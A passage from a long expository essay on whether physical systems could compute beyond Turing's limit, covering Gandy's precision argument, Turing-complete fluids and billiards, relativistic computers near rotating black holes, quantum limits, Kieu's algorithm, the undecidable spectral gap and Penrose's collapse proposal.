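Gandy's argument relies on what he calls a precision ratio, which is the largest value a quantity can take in the machine divided by the smallest difference the machine can control or measure. A one-metre rod accurate to a tenth of a millimetre has a ratio of 10,000. Gandy sets no upper limit on the ratios that engineers might achieve, but a design is a finite list of instructions that has to include the tolerances. When Turing built a speech encoder during the Second World War, for instance, some of its resistors had to be accurate to about one per cent, and these cost more than the standard ones.

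In the examples that Gandy examines, the tolerances depend on the halting problem. To detect the step that corresponds to the nth program to halt, a machine must control its input to within about 2⁻ⁿ. A designer who wants correct answers about the first J programs must therefore know how late the last halting program among them halts, and this number grows faster than any computable function of J. The slowest five-state, two-symbol Turing machine to halt from a blank tape takes 47,176,870 steps. At least one six-state machine takes more steps to halt than a power tower of fifteen 10s.

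Gandy answers the possible objection that Turing machines have an unfair advantage because their time and memory are unlimited. He says that for any problem a Turing machine can solve, we can calculate from J how much time and memory it will need. There is no such calculation for the precision an analogue machine needs to settle an undecidable problem. Amplifying a weak signal does not help, because the designer would need to know how much amplification is enough.

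Gandy applies the same reasoning to patterns that grow. In 1974 William Hanf described a finite set of tiles that can cover an infinite plane, but only in an uncomputable pattern. A crystal whose molecules fitted together like these tiles might grow by trial and error, extending until it got stuck, then undoing some of its growth and trying another arrangement. Gandy shows that this process would eventually get any given part of the pattern right. But there is no computable limit on how far the wrong arrangements may grow before they get stuck, so an observer could not tell when that part was final.

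Gandy's claim covers only machines that obey standard physical laws. It would fail in Penrose's toy universe, where anyone can read the answer in the next state. The claim is also about what people can design, but the fact that nobody designed the brain matters little here, because an evolved device would need the same precision. By the previous section's estimate, thermal noise leaves about 14 meaningful binary digits in a neuron's voltage. In Gandy's example, that would be enough to detect only about the first 14 programs to halt.

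### Fluids and billiard tables that compute

Recent mathematical work has found undecidable questions in much simpler classical systems, and these results are easily mistaken for hypercomputation. Unlike chaos, undecidability would limit prediction even for someone with perfect knowledge of the system's state (Quanta Magazine, 2025).

Moore (1990) distinguished ordinary chaos from a stronger kind of unpredictability. In a standard model of chaos, the state is an endless row of digits that shifts by one place at each step. Small errors grow, but anyone who has the whole row can find a digit's future value by looking further along it, and questions about long-run behaviour are easy to answer. Moore changed the rule so that the digits near a central position determine how far the row shifts and which digits change. The system can then simulate a Turing machine, and some questions about its long-run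 behaviour become undecidable.

Some fluid flows can also simulate any Turing machine. Cardona, Miranda and Peralta-Salas review steady examples without viscosity in *Towards a Fluid computer* (2024). The starting position of a speck of dust in such a flow encodes a program, and the current carries the speck into a certain region if and only if the program halts. Dyhr, González-Prieto and colleagues extend the result to viscous fluids in *Turing complete Navier-Stokes steady states via cosymplectic geometry* (2025). Wolpert and Korbel point out that such flows differ in important ways from systems that emulate a universal machine in the formal sense. They also mention the mathematician Terence Tao's suggestion that computation in fluids may be connected with blow-up, in which a fluid's speed becomes infinite in a finite time. Tao imagined a pattern of flow that builds a smaller, faster copy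 of itself, which then does the same, much like Davies's shrinking machine.

Miranda and Ramos (2025), in *Two-Dimensional Billiards Are Turing Complete*, proved that for any Turing machine, one can construct a flat table with fixed walls on which a single frictionless, point-sized ball carries out the machine's computation. Earlier constructions needed many balls, a third dimension or moving walls.

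The ball's position along a line encodes both the tape's contents and the head's location. If the tape has 1s in cells 0 and 1 and the head is at cell 0, the ball crosses the line at 47/81 of its length. When the head moves one cell to the right, the ball next crosses a similar line at 209/243. Parabolic walls produce this change, which divides the position by 3 and adds 2/3. To read a symbol, the ball strikes a zigzag wall whose segments slope one way above positions that encode a 0 and the other way above positions that encode a 1. The ball then goes down a different corridor for each symbol.

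The ball's motion is periodic if and only if the computation halts, in which case the ball hits a final wall at a right angle and retraces its path. Therefore, no Turing machine can determine, for every computable starting point, whether the motion is periodic.

As with the Game of Life, this question is undecidable even though the motion is computable, and the table is not a halting oracle. A Turing machine can follow the ball through any finite number of steps of the computation, because the positions that encode those steps are all rational numbers.

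Miranda and Ramos also exclude constructions that build the answers into the set-up. A builder who already knew which programs halt could arrange the walls to send each ball to the right place without any computation, and the uncomputability would then come from the builder's knowledge. Less obviously, the ball's starting position could encode the machine's whole future, with later steps making ever smaller differences to the position. Such a position could still be computable in the sense that a program can approximate it as closely as required. Gandy's function f similarly uses steps too small to notice to record the programs that halt late. Miranda and Ramos rule out this kind of encoding by requiring a program that gives the exact starting position in finite time.

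They suggest that similar undecidable questions may arise for gases of hard spheres and, by analogy, for planets that pass very close to one another. Their table is as idealised as the sharp wedge of the scatter machine, because its zigzag walls have infinitely many segments. If the encoding line is one metre long, the segments are only about 0.3 nanometres wide, the width of a few atoms, when the head is six cells to the right of its starting cell. A real table could therefore follow a computation only while the head stayed within a few cells of there.

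## Computing through black holes and other relativistic spacetimes

The accelerating machines of Newtonian mechanics all need something to become infinitely fast, infinitely energetic or infinitely small. General relativity, Einstein's non-quantum theory of gravity, suggests a way round this, because two clocks that separate can measure different amounts of time. If the difference could be infinite, a computer could run for ever at its ordinary speed while its user waited an hour.

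The logician István Németi lectured on this idea in 1987–88, and the philosopher Itamar Pitowsky published a version in 1990. Two years later Mark Hogarth described the kind of spacetime it needs.

### An endless computation in somebody's past

The proper time of a path through spacetime is the time a clock travelling along it would measure. The causal past of an event is everything that could have sent it a signal at or below the speed of light. A Malament–Hogarth spacetime contains a path of infinite proper time that lies entirely in the causal past of a single event. In *Non-Turing computations via Malament-Hogarth space-times*, Etesi and Németi use such a path to build a halting oracle.

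1. A programmer and a computer start out together. She loads a program and its input, and they fix a coded signal.
2. The computer sets off along the endless path, running the program. If the program halts, the computer sends the signal. Otherwise it sends nothing.
3. The programmer travels to the special event, which takes her a finite time.
4. If the signal has arrived by then, the program halts. If it has not, the program never halts.

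This setup acts as an oracle because the observer can conclude from the absence of a signal that the program never halts. She could not draw that conclusion in flat spacetime, where there is no gravity. Pitowsky imagined a programmer circling the Earth faster and faster, so that a finite time passed on the spaceship while a computer on the ground ran for ever. The acceleration would kill anyone on board. Andréka, Madarász and colleagues explain in *Relativistic computation* (2017) that even an indestructible programmer could learn only that a program halts, never that it doesn't, because the computer's endless run is never wholly in the programmer's past.

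### The rotating black hole

Clocks run more slowly where gravity is stronger, an effect that physicists confirmed in a tower at Harvard in 1960. Near a black hole, this slowing has no upper limit. A programmer who hovered closer and closer to the horizon, the surface from which light cannot escape, could receive an eternity of signals within two hours of her own time. But the force needed to hover would grow without limit. If she fell freely instead, she would reach the singularity at the centre before the later signals caught up with her.

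Rotation removes this difficulty. A rotating black hole, which physicists call a Kerr black hole, has two horizons, at

r± = m ± √(m² − a²)

where m is its mass and a its angular momentum per unit mass, both expressed as lengths. The rotation acts rather like a centrifugal force and slows the fall towards the inner horizon. Etesi and Németi put the computer in a circular orbit outside and let the programmer fall in with a suitable angular momentum. Every signal the computer ever sends can then reach her by the time she arrives at the inner horizon. Neither of them feels any acceleration, and she can avoid the singularity, which is a ring. In a black hole of ten million solar masses, the fall from the outer horizon to the inner one takes at most about five minutes by her clock.

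| Spacetime | Malament–Hogarth? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | No | No event comes after an endless path |
| Black hole without rotation or charge | No | The programmer reaches the singularity too soon |
| Rotating black hole | Yes | The programmer falls in and the computer stays outside |
| Electrically charged black hole | Yes | Electrical repulsion has an effect like that of rotation |
| Anti-de Sitter space | Yes | The computer flies outwards and the programmer stays at home |
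| Gödel's rotating universe | Yes | Some paths loop back into their own past |

Anti-de Sitter space has a negative cosmological constant, whereas the accelerating expansion of our universe points to a positive one. Rotating black holes are the most realistic candidate, since astronomers have good evidence of very large ones at the centres of galaxies.

Etesi and Németi also use two different signals to find out whether one program halts while another does not. A halting oracle could answer that with two queries, so this takes the device no higher than degree 0′. More elaborate spacetimes allow computation beyond 0′. Welch, in *The extent of computation in Malament-Hogarth spacetimes*, credits Hogarth with showing that a suitable spacetime could settle any statement of arithmetic, which covers every finite level of the arithmetical hierarchy.

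### A machine-checked proof

The proof assistant Isabelle has verified the logic of the procedure. Stannett (2023) published the proof, *The Halting Problem is Soluble in Malament-Hogarth Spacetimes*, on 29 April 2023, and the current version is dated 6 February 2026. The proof makes five sets of assumptions.

- **Computation.** A rule turns each configuration of the machine into the next, for as many ticks of the clock as we like. A program halts when two successive configurations are identical.
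- **Places.** Some locations are reachable from others. The proof assumes nothing more about space.
- **Time.** Times are numbers that we can add, multiply and put in order, and some of them count as finite. The proof leaves "finite" undefined.
- **Spacetime.** One location is reachable from every point on an endless path. A second path leads there from the start in a finite time.
- **Signals.** The computer follows the endless path and the user follows the other. The computer sends a signal exactly when the program halts, and the signal is present at every location reachable from where the computer sent it.

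Stannett uses these assumptions to derive a finite waiting time, the same for all programs, after which the user finds a signal if and only if the program halts. The proof does not mention gravity, energy or noise. It assumes that the computer never breaks down or runs out of memory and that the signal always gets through. These are the assumptions that physicists and philosophers dispute.

### Why Gandy's theorem does not apply

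The relativistic computer seems to meet Gandy's conditions for a discrete mechanism, because it consists of two digital machines that exchange signals no faster than light. Yet Gandy proved that such mechanisms compute only Turing-computable functions.

Copeland and colleagues trace the conflict to an unstated assumption in Gandy's first principle, that the immediately preceding state determines each new one. In their version of the device, the observer's machine prints 0 at the start, for "never halts", and changes it to 1 if a signal arrives. If no signal comes, the 0 is final after an hour because the other machine sent nothing at any stage of its run. But that run has no last stage, so no immediately preceding state determines the result.

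Copeland and colleagues still count the device as deterministic, because its starting state and laws fix the outcome and nothing in it is random. The final state is a limit of all the earlier ones. Ord's machine, which runs all programs in rotation, could never mark a 0 as final, but the relativistic observer reaches a moment when every remaining 0 is final.

Whether this counts as computing depends on the definition. The usual notion of an algorithm does not allow a stage that comes after infinitely many others, but several philosophical accounts of physical computation would. On those accounts, such a device would refute even the modest physical Church–Turing thesis if it were physically possible.

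### Signals, horizons and endless machines

The philosophers of science John Earman and John Norton raised several objections in the 1990s, many of them about the signal. The programmer sees the computer's whole future in a few minutes, so the light waves reaching her from outside are squeezed together. Their frequency, and so the energy of each photon, grows without limit as she nears the inner horizon. A computer that transmitted continuously would send her infinite energy.

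Németi's group replies that the computer needs to send only one short message, and that a shield can block all other light. This limits the total energy, but a message sent very late would still arrive as an extremely brief and energetic flash. Németi and Dávid (2006), in *Relativistic Computers and the Turing Barrier*, suggest sending it from a spaceship moving away fast enough to stretch the waves by the right amount beforehand. Andréka and colleagues prefer a "postman", a second spaceship that follows the programmer into the black hole and hands over the message beyond the inner horizon. They have not yet shown that one limit on acceleration would be enough for all postmen, however late they set out.

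A stray flash might also look like the signal. The programmer can guard against this by taking a copy of the program with her. She can estimate from the arrival time when the computer sent the signal, then run the program up to that point and see whether it halts. If no signal arrives, she has no such check, and she could wrongly conclude that the program never halts when in fact the computer broke down or the signal was lost.

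The inner horizon is a more serious problem. Stannett noted in 2008 that Malament–Hogarth spacetimes conflict with the cosmic censorship hypothesis, which Penrose proposed. The strong form of the hypothesis says that the state of the universe at one time should determine everything that happens later. Hogarth proved that this determinism fails in every Malament–Hogarth spacetime. Andréka and colleagues answer that physicists do not generally require a realistic spacetime to be deterministic in this sense. If the hypothesis is right, though, it rules out one of the few ways classical physics might have supplied the uncomputability Penrose was looking for.

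A traveller might also not survive the horizon, because the effect that squeezes the signal amplifies every small disturbance there. Etesi and Németi rely on calculations by the physicist Amos Ori, who found that the tidal forces stay finite. For a black hole of ten million solar masses, they would distort a traveller by less than one part in 10⁵⁵. Lior Burko and Ori found that the radiation might be survivable too, although the particles that such energetic light creates remained a concern. Later work, described in the next part of this section, makes survival look less likely.

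The computer needs unlimited memory, and so an unlimited supply of matter. It also has to work correctly for ever, and Piccinini objects that any real machine will certainly fail at some point in an infinite time. Andréka and colleagues propose a growing fleet of self-reproducing robots that keep restarting the calculation, with later robots built to last longer. This is mathematically possible, because if the chance of failure is one per cent in the first period and halves in each later one, the total never exceeds two per cent. But the robots would need ever more resources to keep becoming more reliable.

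The black hole also has to last. Quantum theory predicts that black holes slowly evaporate, and Németi and Dávid put the lifetime of a very large one at 10¹⁰⁰ years or more. A computer that took 10⁴³ steps a second, about one for each Planck time, would complete some 10¹⁵⁰ steps in 10¹⁰⁰ years. This isn't enough to find out by simulation whether every six-state Turing machine halts, because at least one runs for far longer before halting. Németi and Dávid suggest that robots could sustain the black hole by feeding it matter, but they concede that this may be impossible if the expansion of the universe accelerates forever.

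### A quantum limit on speeding up a computer

Borsten and Kim (2026), in *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity*, look for a more general obstacle. They define the time advantage α as the computer's proper time divided by the observer's. A halting oracle of this kind requires an infinite α. They argue that quantum effects keep α finite, and that over long periods its logarithm can grow only in proportion to the observer's time and to the energy that the observer and computer can withstand.

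The derivation is simplest in flat spacetime, where it extends the familiar story of the twin who travels at high speed and returns younger.

1. The observer accelerates steadily at a rate a for a time τ on her own clock. The computer coasts between the same two events, which gives it the longest possible proper time.
2. Special relativity gives the computer a time of (2c/a) sinh(aτ/2c), where c is the speed of light. The time advantage is therefore α = sinh(x)/x, with x = aτ/2c.
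3. By the Unruh effect, a prediction of quantum field theory, an accelerating observer finds empty space warm. The temperature T satisfies kT = ħa/2πc, where k is Boltzmann's constant and ħ is the reduced Planck constant.
4. An observer who can survive temperatures only up to T therefore cannot accelerate at more than 2πckT/ħ. Putting this value into step 2 gives

ln α ≤ πkTτ/ħ

If the observer accelerates at the rate of gravity on Earth, the computer runs for about 170 years while the observer ages ten, and for about 30,000 years while the observer ages twenty. The Unruh temperature is about 4 × 10⁻²⁰ kelvin, so the heat is harmless. An observer who could survive Unruh temperatures up to 300 kelvin, about room temperature, could accelerate at about 7 × 10²² metres per second squared, far more than any material could bear. The logarithm of α could then grow by 1.2 × 10¹⁴ every second, and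 the computer could run for about 5 × 10³¹ years in one trillionth of a second for the observer.

So the bound does not restrict engineers in practice. It matters because it is finite, and a program that has not halted after 5 × 10³¹ years may still halt later. The bound closely resembles the Bekenstein bound in form, with the observer's time in place of the size of the computer's memory.

Quantum effects also pose a problem in anti-de Sitter space, which, unlike flat spacetime, is a Malament–Hogarth spacetime. During its infinite journey, the computer is exposed to a constant, possibly very low temperature. Any environment above absolute zero occasionally produces a particle of very high energy, and in an infinite time the computer will almost surely encounter one that destroys it. A computer that can withstand energies of 100kT has an expected lifetime roughly e⁹⁹, or 10⁴³, times as long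 as one that can withstand only kT, but that lifetime is still finite.

Borsten and Kim first address the problem that a rotating black hole evaporates. A bath of radiation at the hole's temperature would keep it from shrinking but would eventually destroy the computer outside. The computer's running time is again finite, so the absence of a signal no longer proves that the program never halts.

The exact bound holds less firmly here. The programmer can make her own journey as short as she likes by falling faster, so a single fall can exceed the permitted rate of speed-up. The bound survives only as an average over many falls, and only if she cannot cross the inner horizon and try again in the region beyond. To rule out a crossing, Borsten and Kim invoke the no-transmission principle, a conjecture about quantum gravity by Netta Engelhardt and Gary Horowitz, which implies that the inner horizon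 burns up anyone who tries to cross it. They also cite mathematical results showing that small disturbances generally make the geometry at the inner horizon too rough for its curvature to vary continuously. A black hole with the maximum possible rotation or charge has zero temperature, so heat need not destroy the computer, and the argument then depends entirely on the conjecture.

Their argument also applies only to observers and computers made of ordinary, sizeable matter. If a machine could scan a person's brain and transmit the information as light, no proper time would pass for the "observer" on the way, so the speed-up would be infinite. Quantum teleportation might do the same for a mind that depended on quantum states. These cases escape the bound, but if the light returns from a distant mirror after a thousand years, the computer has run for only a thousand years. Without a Malament–Hogarth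 spacetime, the observer therefore has no halting oracle, despite the unlimited speed-up.

In Borsten and Kim's result, which depends partly on conjectures, the classical theory appears to allow a halting oracle and quantum effects remove it. This reverses the expectation that uncomputability would enter physics through quantum theory.

### Why a brain could not work this way

None of this could happen inside a head, where time passes at almost the same rate throughout. Earth's gravity makes a clock at the top of the brain run about 1.6 parts in 10¹⁷ faster than one 15 centimetres lower. Over eighty years spent upright, this adds up to about 40 billionths of a second, whereas a single nerve impulse lasts about a thousandth of a second. A larger difference would still not help, because a halting oracle needs an endless computation in the past of some event in the person's life, and no part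 of a brain runs for ever.

Etesi and Németi mention the thesis that the human brain realises only Turing-computable functions, but do not argue against it. In their setup, a programmer uses a computer and a black hole to learn which programs halt. This requires no special ability of her brain, and a robot that made the same journey would learn the same thing.

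## Whether quantum mechanics adds computing power beyond Turing's limit

Quantum effects seem to rule out the halting oracle that general relativity allows, but quantum theory might still allow a different one. All matter is quantum mechanical, so such an oracle could fit inside a human head.

### Simulating a quantum computer with pencil and paper

In 1982 Richard Feynman pointed out that the natural way to simulate a quantum system on an ordinary computer takes exponentially longer than the system itself. This slowdown doesn't limit what the computer can compute. Bernstein and Vazirani (1997), in *Quantum Complexity Theory*, worked out the details of the quantum Turing machine, which Deutsch had described in 1985. It has a tape and a finite program like any Turing machine, but one instruction can lead to several configurations at once. Each configuration has an amplitude, a complex number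 whose squared magnitude gives the probability of finding that configuration on measurement.

Amplitudes can be negative, so two routes to the same result can cancel. For example, one operation turns 0 into a superposition of 0 and 1, with amplitude 1/√2 for each. It does the same to 1, except that the amplitude for ending at 1 is −1/√2. If we apply it once to a 0 and measure, we find 0 or 1 with equal probability. If we apply it twice before measuring, the two routes to 1 have amplitudes ½ and −½, which add up to 0, while the two routes to 0 have amplitudes ½ and ½, which add up to 1, so we always find 0.

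A clerk could do this arithmetic, and could handle a longer computation the same way, by multiplying the amplitudes along each route, adding the products for routes that end in the same configuration, and squaring the size of each sum. A computation of 200 steps with two options at each step has about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ routes, too many for any clerk to finish, but the procedure is still finite and mechanical.

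Bernstein and Vazirani show that rounding errors in a quantum computation add up from step to step rather than multiply. Accuracy of 2.5 parts in a billion at each step, or about 29 binary digits, is enough to get the final probabilities of a million-step computation right to within one per cent. The number of digits needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, whereas in Siegelmann's neural networks it grows in proportion to the number of steps. Bernstein and Vazirani conclude that the quantum Turing machine is a discrete device, not an analogue one.

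### Amplitudes with uncomputable digits

This argument assumes the clerk can work out the amplitudes. Bernstein and Vazirani warn that a designer could otherwise "smuggle" hard-to-compute quantities into a machine's probabilities, for example by using the digits of the rod described earlier. They therefore allow only amplitudes that an ordinary algorithm can calculate efficiently.

According to *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020), Leonard Adleman, Jonathan DeMarrais and Ming-Deh Huang proved that quantum machines with arbitrary complex amplitudes can solve problems of any Turing degree in polynomial time.

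Suppose that one instruction rotates a quantum bit through an angle θ whose digits encode an oracle. A measurement after one rotation gives 1 with probability sin²θ, so repeated trials yield an estimate of θ. Quantum mechanics allows a faster method, in which the machine rotates the bit many times before measuring it. After a thousand rotations the total angle is 1,000θ, so the same measurement error means an error in θ only a thousandth as large. Each further binary digit then takes about twice as many operations, instead of four times as many trials.

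In polynomial time the machine can still read only a logarithmic number of digits, but as with the fixed-precision cannon, that is enough if the inputs are written with many more symbols than necessary.

Quantum theory only makes the reading faster. The uncomputability comes from θ, as it came from the rod or the wedge in the classical designs, so a computable θ would add no power. Something physical must also set the angle, such as the setting of a polariser or the length of a pulse, and Bernstein and Vazirani do not assume that anyone can control these with unlimited precision.

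### Why random outcomes do not help

Measurement outcomes are random in standard quantum theory, and an endless random sequence is almost surely uncomputable. This is a good reason to distinguish, as Ord does, between whether the universe contains hypercomputation and whether anyone can harness it.

Karel de Leeuw, Edward Moore, Claude Shannon and Norman Shapiro proved in 1956 that a machine that can toss a fair coin computes no function that an ordinary machine cannot. The earlier argument about coin-tossing machines assumed that each answer is right with probability at least two thirds, but this theorem also covers machines that hardly ever succeed.

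1. Suppose that a coin-tossing machine has some chance above zero, however small, of getting every value of the function right.
2. Its successes cannot be spread evenly over all possible sequences of tosses, unless it nearly always succeeds. Some finite opening run of tosses must raise its chance of success above two thirds.
3. Write that opening run into the program, and let the machine toss its coin only from there on. The new machine is right with probability above two thirds.
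4. The earlier argument now applies, so an ordinary Turing machine can compute the function.

A machine could toss a coin ten times to guess whether ten particular programs halt, then rely on those guesses. All ten would be right about once in a thousand attempts. But an ordinary program can contain the same ten correct bits, even if nobody knows what they are.

*Coins, Quantum Measurements, and Turing's Barrier* accepts that probabilistic Turing machines are no more capable than ordinary ones, but argues that quantum computing might pass Turing's limit in some other way. The result about probabilistic machines requires a coin with a computable bias, unlike the coin in Siegelmann's network. The random outcomes of a standard quantum computer meet this condition because its amplitudes are computable, and computable amplitudes give computable probabilities.

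### Kieu's algorithm for Hilbert's tenth problem

The most detailed proposal for quantum hypercomputation comes from the physicist Tien Kieu. In *Quantum adiabatic algorithm for Hilbert's tenth problem*, he claims to have a single procedure that can tell whether any given Diophantine equation has a solution in non-negative whole numbers. In 1970, Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no Turing machine can do this. Kieu's procedure is meant to use finite resources and finish in finite time, and its claimed extra power does not come from uncomputable amplitudes or randomness.

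The equation x² = 61(y + 1)² + 1 can serve as an example.

1. Move everything to one side and square it, which gives (x² − 61(y + 1)² − 1)². This expression is 0 at a solution and at least 1 everywhere else.
2. Design a quantum system whose energy is given by this expression, with x and y as, say, the numbers of photons in two modes of light. Its lowest possible energy is 0 if the equation has a solution, and higher if it does not.
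3. Start with a different system whose lowest-energy state is easy to prepare, and slowly turn it into the system from step 2. The quantum adiabatic theorem says that a system in its lowest state will stay there, under suitable conditions, if the change is slow enough.
4. Measure x and y and put them into the equation. If they solve it, there is a solution. If they do not, and the system really was in its lowest state, there is none.

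The experimenter has to know that the change was slow enough, but the necessary time depends on the gaps between energy levels along the way, and no formula gives it in advance for every equation. Kieu proposed a test in which the experimenter repeats the process more and more slowly until one state turns up in more than half of the measurements, and identifies this as the lowest-energy state. He proved that the test works for systems with two states, and argued that it also works for the infinitely many states his algorithm needs.

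Warren Smith found counterexamples, small systems in which a state other than the lowest one turns up more than half of the time. An experimenter who relied on the test could therefore conclude that an equation has no solution when it has one. Hodges endorsed this refutation in 2005 and criticised such designs more generally. Kieu answered in *Reply to Andrew Hodges*.

Precision is a serious problem even without Smith's counterexamples. The smallest solution of the equation above is x = 1,766,319,049 and y = 226,153,979. There, the term 61(y + 1)² is about 3.1 × 10¹⁸. If the apparatus represented the coefficient 61 with an error of one part in 10¹⁸, the energy of the true solution would rise from 0 to almost 10. The pair x = 8 and y = 0 is not a solution, but its energy of 4 would then be lower. Other equations need far greater precision, and no computable formula gives the precision needed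 for every equation.

In *Hypercomputability of quantum adiabatic processes*, Kieu stresses that the method works in infinite-dimensional spaces and that its answers are correct only with some probability. He thinks the usual impossibility proofs therefore do not apply to it. By the 1956 theorem, probability alone cannot exempt the method from those proofs, and infinitely many dimensions do not obviously exempt it either. Suppose that finitely many levels carry almost all the probability during a run, and that a Turing machine can work out how many. The machine could then simulate the run and apply Kieu's test itself. If the test always worked, the machine would solve Hilbert's tenth problem, which is impossible. So either no Turing machine can approximate the process or the test sometimes fails, and Smith's examples show that such a test can fail.

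### The spectral gap and finite pieces of matter

*Undecidability in Physics* (Perales-Eceiza, Cubitt and colleagues, 2024) surveys the many undecidable questions that physicists have found in quantum theory. The best known is whether a material has a spectral gap. *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap* (Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf, 2015) proves this question undecidable by encoding the halting problem in it. The proof uses a square grid of atoms with the same interactions between neighbours everywhere. Such a material is "gapped" if its lowest energy level stays separated from the next by at least a fixed amount as the grid grows without limit, and "gapless" if the levels above the lowest merge into a continuum. For each number n, the paper constructs a material that is gapped if a universal Turing machine halts on input n and gapless if it does not.

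1. One of the numbers that describe the interactions has the digits of n written into it.
2. The lowest-energy state of a row of atoms contains the whole history of a computation in superposition. The computation reads off n and then runs the universal machine on it.
3. The interactions also force the atoms into a pattern of tiles that never repeats. It contains squares of ever larger sizes, and each square carries a copy of the computation, with as much tape and time as its size permits.
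4. A computation that halts costs a little energy. If the machine halts on n, every sufficiently large square adds this cost, and the total grows with the area of the grid. This pushes the continuum of levels away from a separate lowest state and leaves a gap. If the machine never halts, no square adds the cost and the material stays gapless.

All the numbers in the construction are computable, so it contains no hidden oracle. The undecidability arises because the question concerns grids of unlimited size. For any finite grid, a Turing machine can calculate the energy levels with ordinary matrix algebra. As the grid grows, one of these materials may look gapless over an enormous range of sizes and then suddenly acquire a gap, and no algorithm can determine the size at which this happens for every such material.

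Suppose a piece of this material had roughly 10²⁶ atoms, about as many as a brain. If its gap had already appeared at that size, a physicist might be able to measure it, but a Turing machine could also calculate it. If the gap would appear only in a larger piece, measuring this one would not reveal it. Either way, the material would not work as a halting oracle.

Wolpert (2024), in *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*, argues more generally that such undecidable properties do not conflict with the physical Church–Turing thesis because nobody can measure them experimentally. He adds that nobody has proposed an experiment on a closed, fully specified system whose result a Turing machine could not in principle calculate beforehand. This seems slightly too strong, since Kieu's algorithm and the relativistic computer are both such proposals, but nobody has shown that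 either could work.

The materials are also very unlike brain tissue. Cubitt and colleagues say that each atom needs an enormous number of possible states, and that they do not know whether the result still holds if the interactions change slightly. They also left open whether it holds for a single line of atoms, and *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap in One Dimension* (2018) later showed that it does.

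### Whether Penrose's collapse is uncomputable

Penrose expects an uncomputable rule to replace the random outcomes of quantum measurement, but no one has written down such a rule. The definite part of his proposal, a formula for how long a superposition lasts, is computable. Versions of the proposal precise enough to simulate, such as Diósi's, have random outcomes, so they would not let a computer compute any function that a Turing machine can't.

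Suppose a device used collapse to answer halting questions and was right at least two thirds of the time. If its outcomes had the probabilities that standard quantum theory predicts, a Turing machine could calculate those probabilities and give the same answers. To answer such questions, the missing rule for collapse must therefore make some outcomes more frequent than the standard theory allows. Penrose has not said which outcomes, or how much their frequencies would change.

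Experiments so far have tested whether collapse happens at all. In Diósi's model, collapse constantly jostles charged particles, so ordinary matter should give off faint radiation. Sandro Donadi and colleagues, including Diósi, looked for this radiation with a germanium detector deep under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, and in 2021 they reported no excess that could be due to collapse. The prediction depends on how far the model spreads out the mass of each atomic nucleus. Penrose had suggested using the spread of the nucleus's own quantum state, which is about 0.05 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres in the germanium crystal. To fit the data, the spread had to be at least 0.54 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres, which ruled out this simplest version of the model. In 2025 the XENON collaboration, which runs a dark-matter detector in the same laboratory, improved on the best previous limit by a factor of about five.

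These results do not refute Penrose's own proposal, because the radiation follows from Diósi's equations, and Penrose gives no equations for how collapse happens. A direct test would keep a heavy object in a superposition for longer than his formula permits. In 2025 physicists in Vienna reported interference with clusters of more than 7,000 sodium atoms, each cluster about 8 nanometres across. If we treat each cluster as a uniform ball, as we did the water droplets earlier, the formula gives its superposition a lifetime of about 2,000 years. The clusters crossed the apparatus in a small fraction of a second, so the experiment could not have revealed the collapse that Penrose expects. Even detecting collapse would not show whether its outcomes were random or followed an uncomputable rule.

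### From unprovable truths to non-algorithmic physics

In *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025) instead use the incompleteness theorems to argue for uncomputable physics.

1. A complete theory of quantum gravity would be a formal system, with a finite list of axioms and mechanical rules of inference, from which spacetime itself would emerge.
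2. The system would have to be consistent and include arithmetic, so by Gödel's theorem it could not prove every truth it can express. Theorems by Alfred Tarski and Gregory Chaitin add that it could not define its own notion of truth, or settle statements above a certain complexity.
3. Some of the unprovable truths are physical facts, such as the exact microscopic state of a black hole.
4. A full account of nature therefore needs something non-algorithmic. They add a "truth predicate", which certifies true statements by means of axioms that no program can list.
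5. A computer simulation would have to leave the truth predicate out, so the universe cannot be a simulation.

Redden (2025), in *Provability vs. Execution*, replies that a computer can carry out a system's rules step by step even if some questions about the system can't be settled by proof, as with the Game of Life. The universe would be impossible to simulate only if some physical process had to resolve an undecidable question before it could continue. This is right, but Redden wrongly uses the Church–Turing thesis, which concerns only what human clerks can compute, to explain why nobody has shown that a hypercomputer can be physically built.

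The third step in the argument seems the weakest. Gödel's theorem supplies statements of arithmetic, such as the one expressing the theory's own consistency. Faizal and colleagues assert that such statements correspond to "empirically meaningful facts" but do not derive a measurable quantity from any of them.

A recent result also shows that unprovability does not imply uncomputability, even in quantum physics. Shiraishi (2026), in *Frustration-freeness is decidable but unprovable*, considers grids of particles that each have d possible states. A material is frustration-free if, for every grid size, some state of the whole grid gives every pair of neighbours its lowest possible energy. Shiraishi proves that for each d there is a critical grid size such that any material that meets this condition at that size meets it at every size. A Turing machine with the critical size for a given d in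 its program can therefore decide whether any material with that d is frustration-free by checking a single finite grid.

Yet Shiraishi also constructs a frustration-free material that the standard axioms of mathematics, if they are consistent, cannot prove to be frustration-free. Its interactions encode a program that searches those axioms for a contradiction, so using the axioms to prove the material frustration-free would also prove them consistent, which Gödel's theorem rules out. This result is compatible with the question being computable for each d, because no algorithm can calculate the critical size for every d. For this material's d, the standard axioms prove that a critical size exists but cannot prove that any particular number is large enough.

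Wolpert's work counts against the claim that a simulated universe is logically impossible. He proves that if a Turing machine can simulate a universe, and that universe can contain a universal computer, then a computer inside it can simulate the whole universe, including itself. Wolpert does not assume that our universe meets these two conditions, but Faizal and colleagues would have to show that it fails to meet at least one of them. They cannot show this from incompleteness alone, because a universe that meets both conditions also contains undecidable questions.

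Romero (2026), in *Spacetime singularities and incompleteness*, also denies that Gödel's theorem prevents physicists from axiomatising individual theories. If a statement that matters to physics is unprovable, they can choose different axioms that prove it. The new axioms will leave other statements unprovable, but a physical theory only has to settle statements that bear on physics.

The truth predicate acts as an oracle. If it covered every truth of arithmetic, it would be as powerful as the oracle that combines all the finite levels of the Turing jump hierarchy. Faizal and colleagues suggest that it acts in nature through gravitational collapse, but they give no equation for how it would select an outcome. They take from Lucas and Penrose the idea that human understanding can reach unprovable truths, so their conclusion is not independent evidence that minds exceed Turing machines.

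## What evidence could show that a mind or machine exceeds Turing's limit

No established physical theory provides a usable oracle, but if a person or device kept giving correct answers to an uncomputable problem, this might point to hypercomputation even if nobody could explain it. A halting oracle is a natural benchmark because it correctly determines whether any program halts. We could ask a candidate whether various programs halt and count its mistakes.

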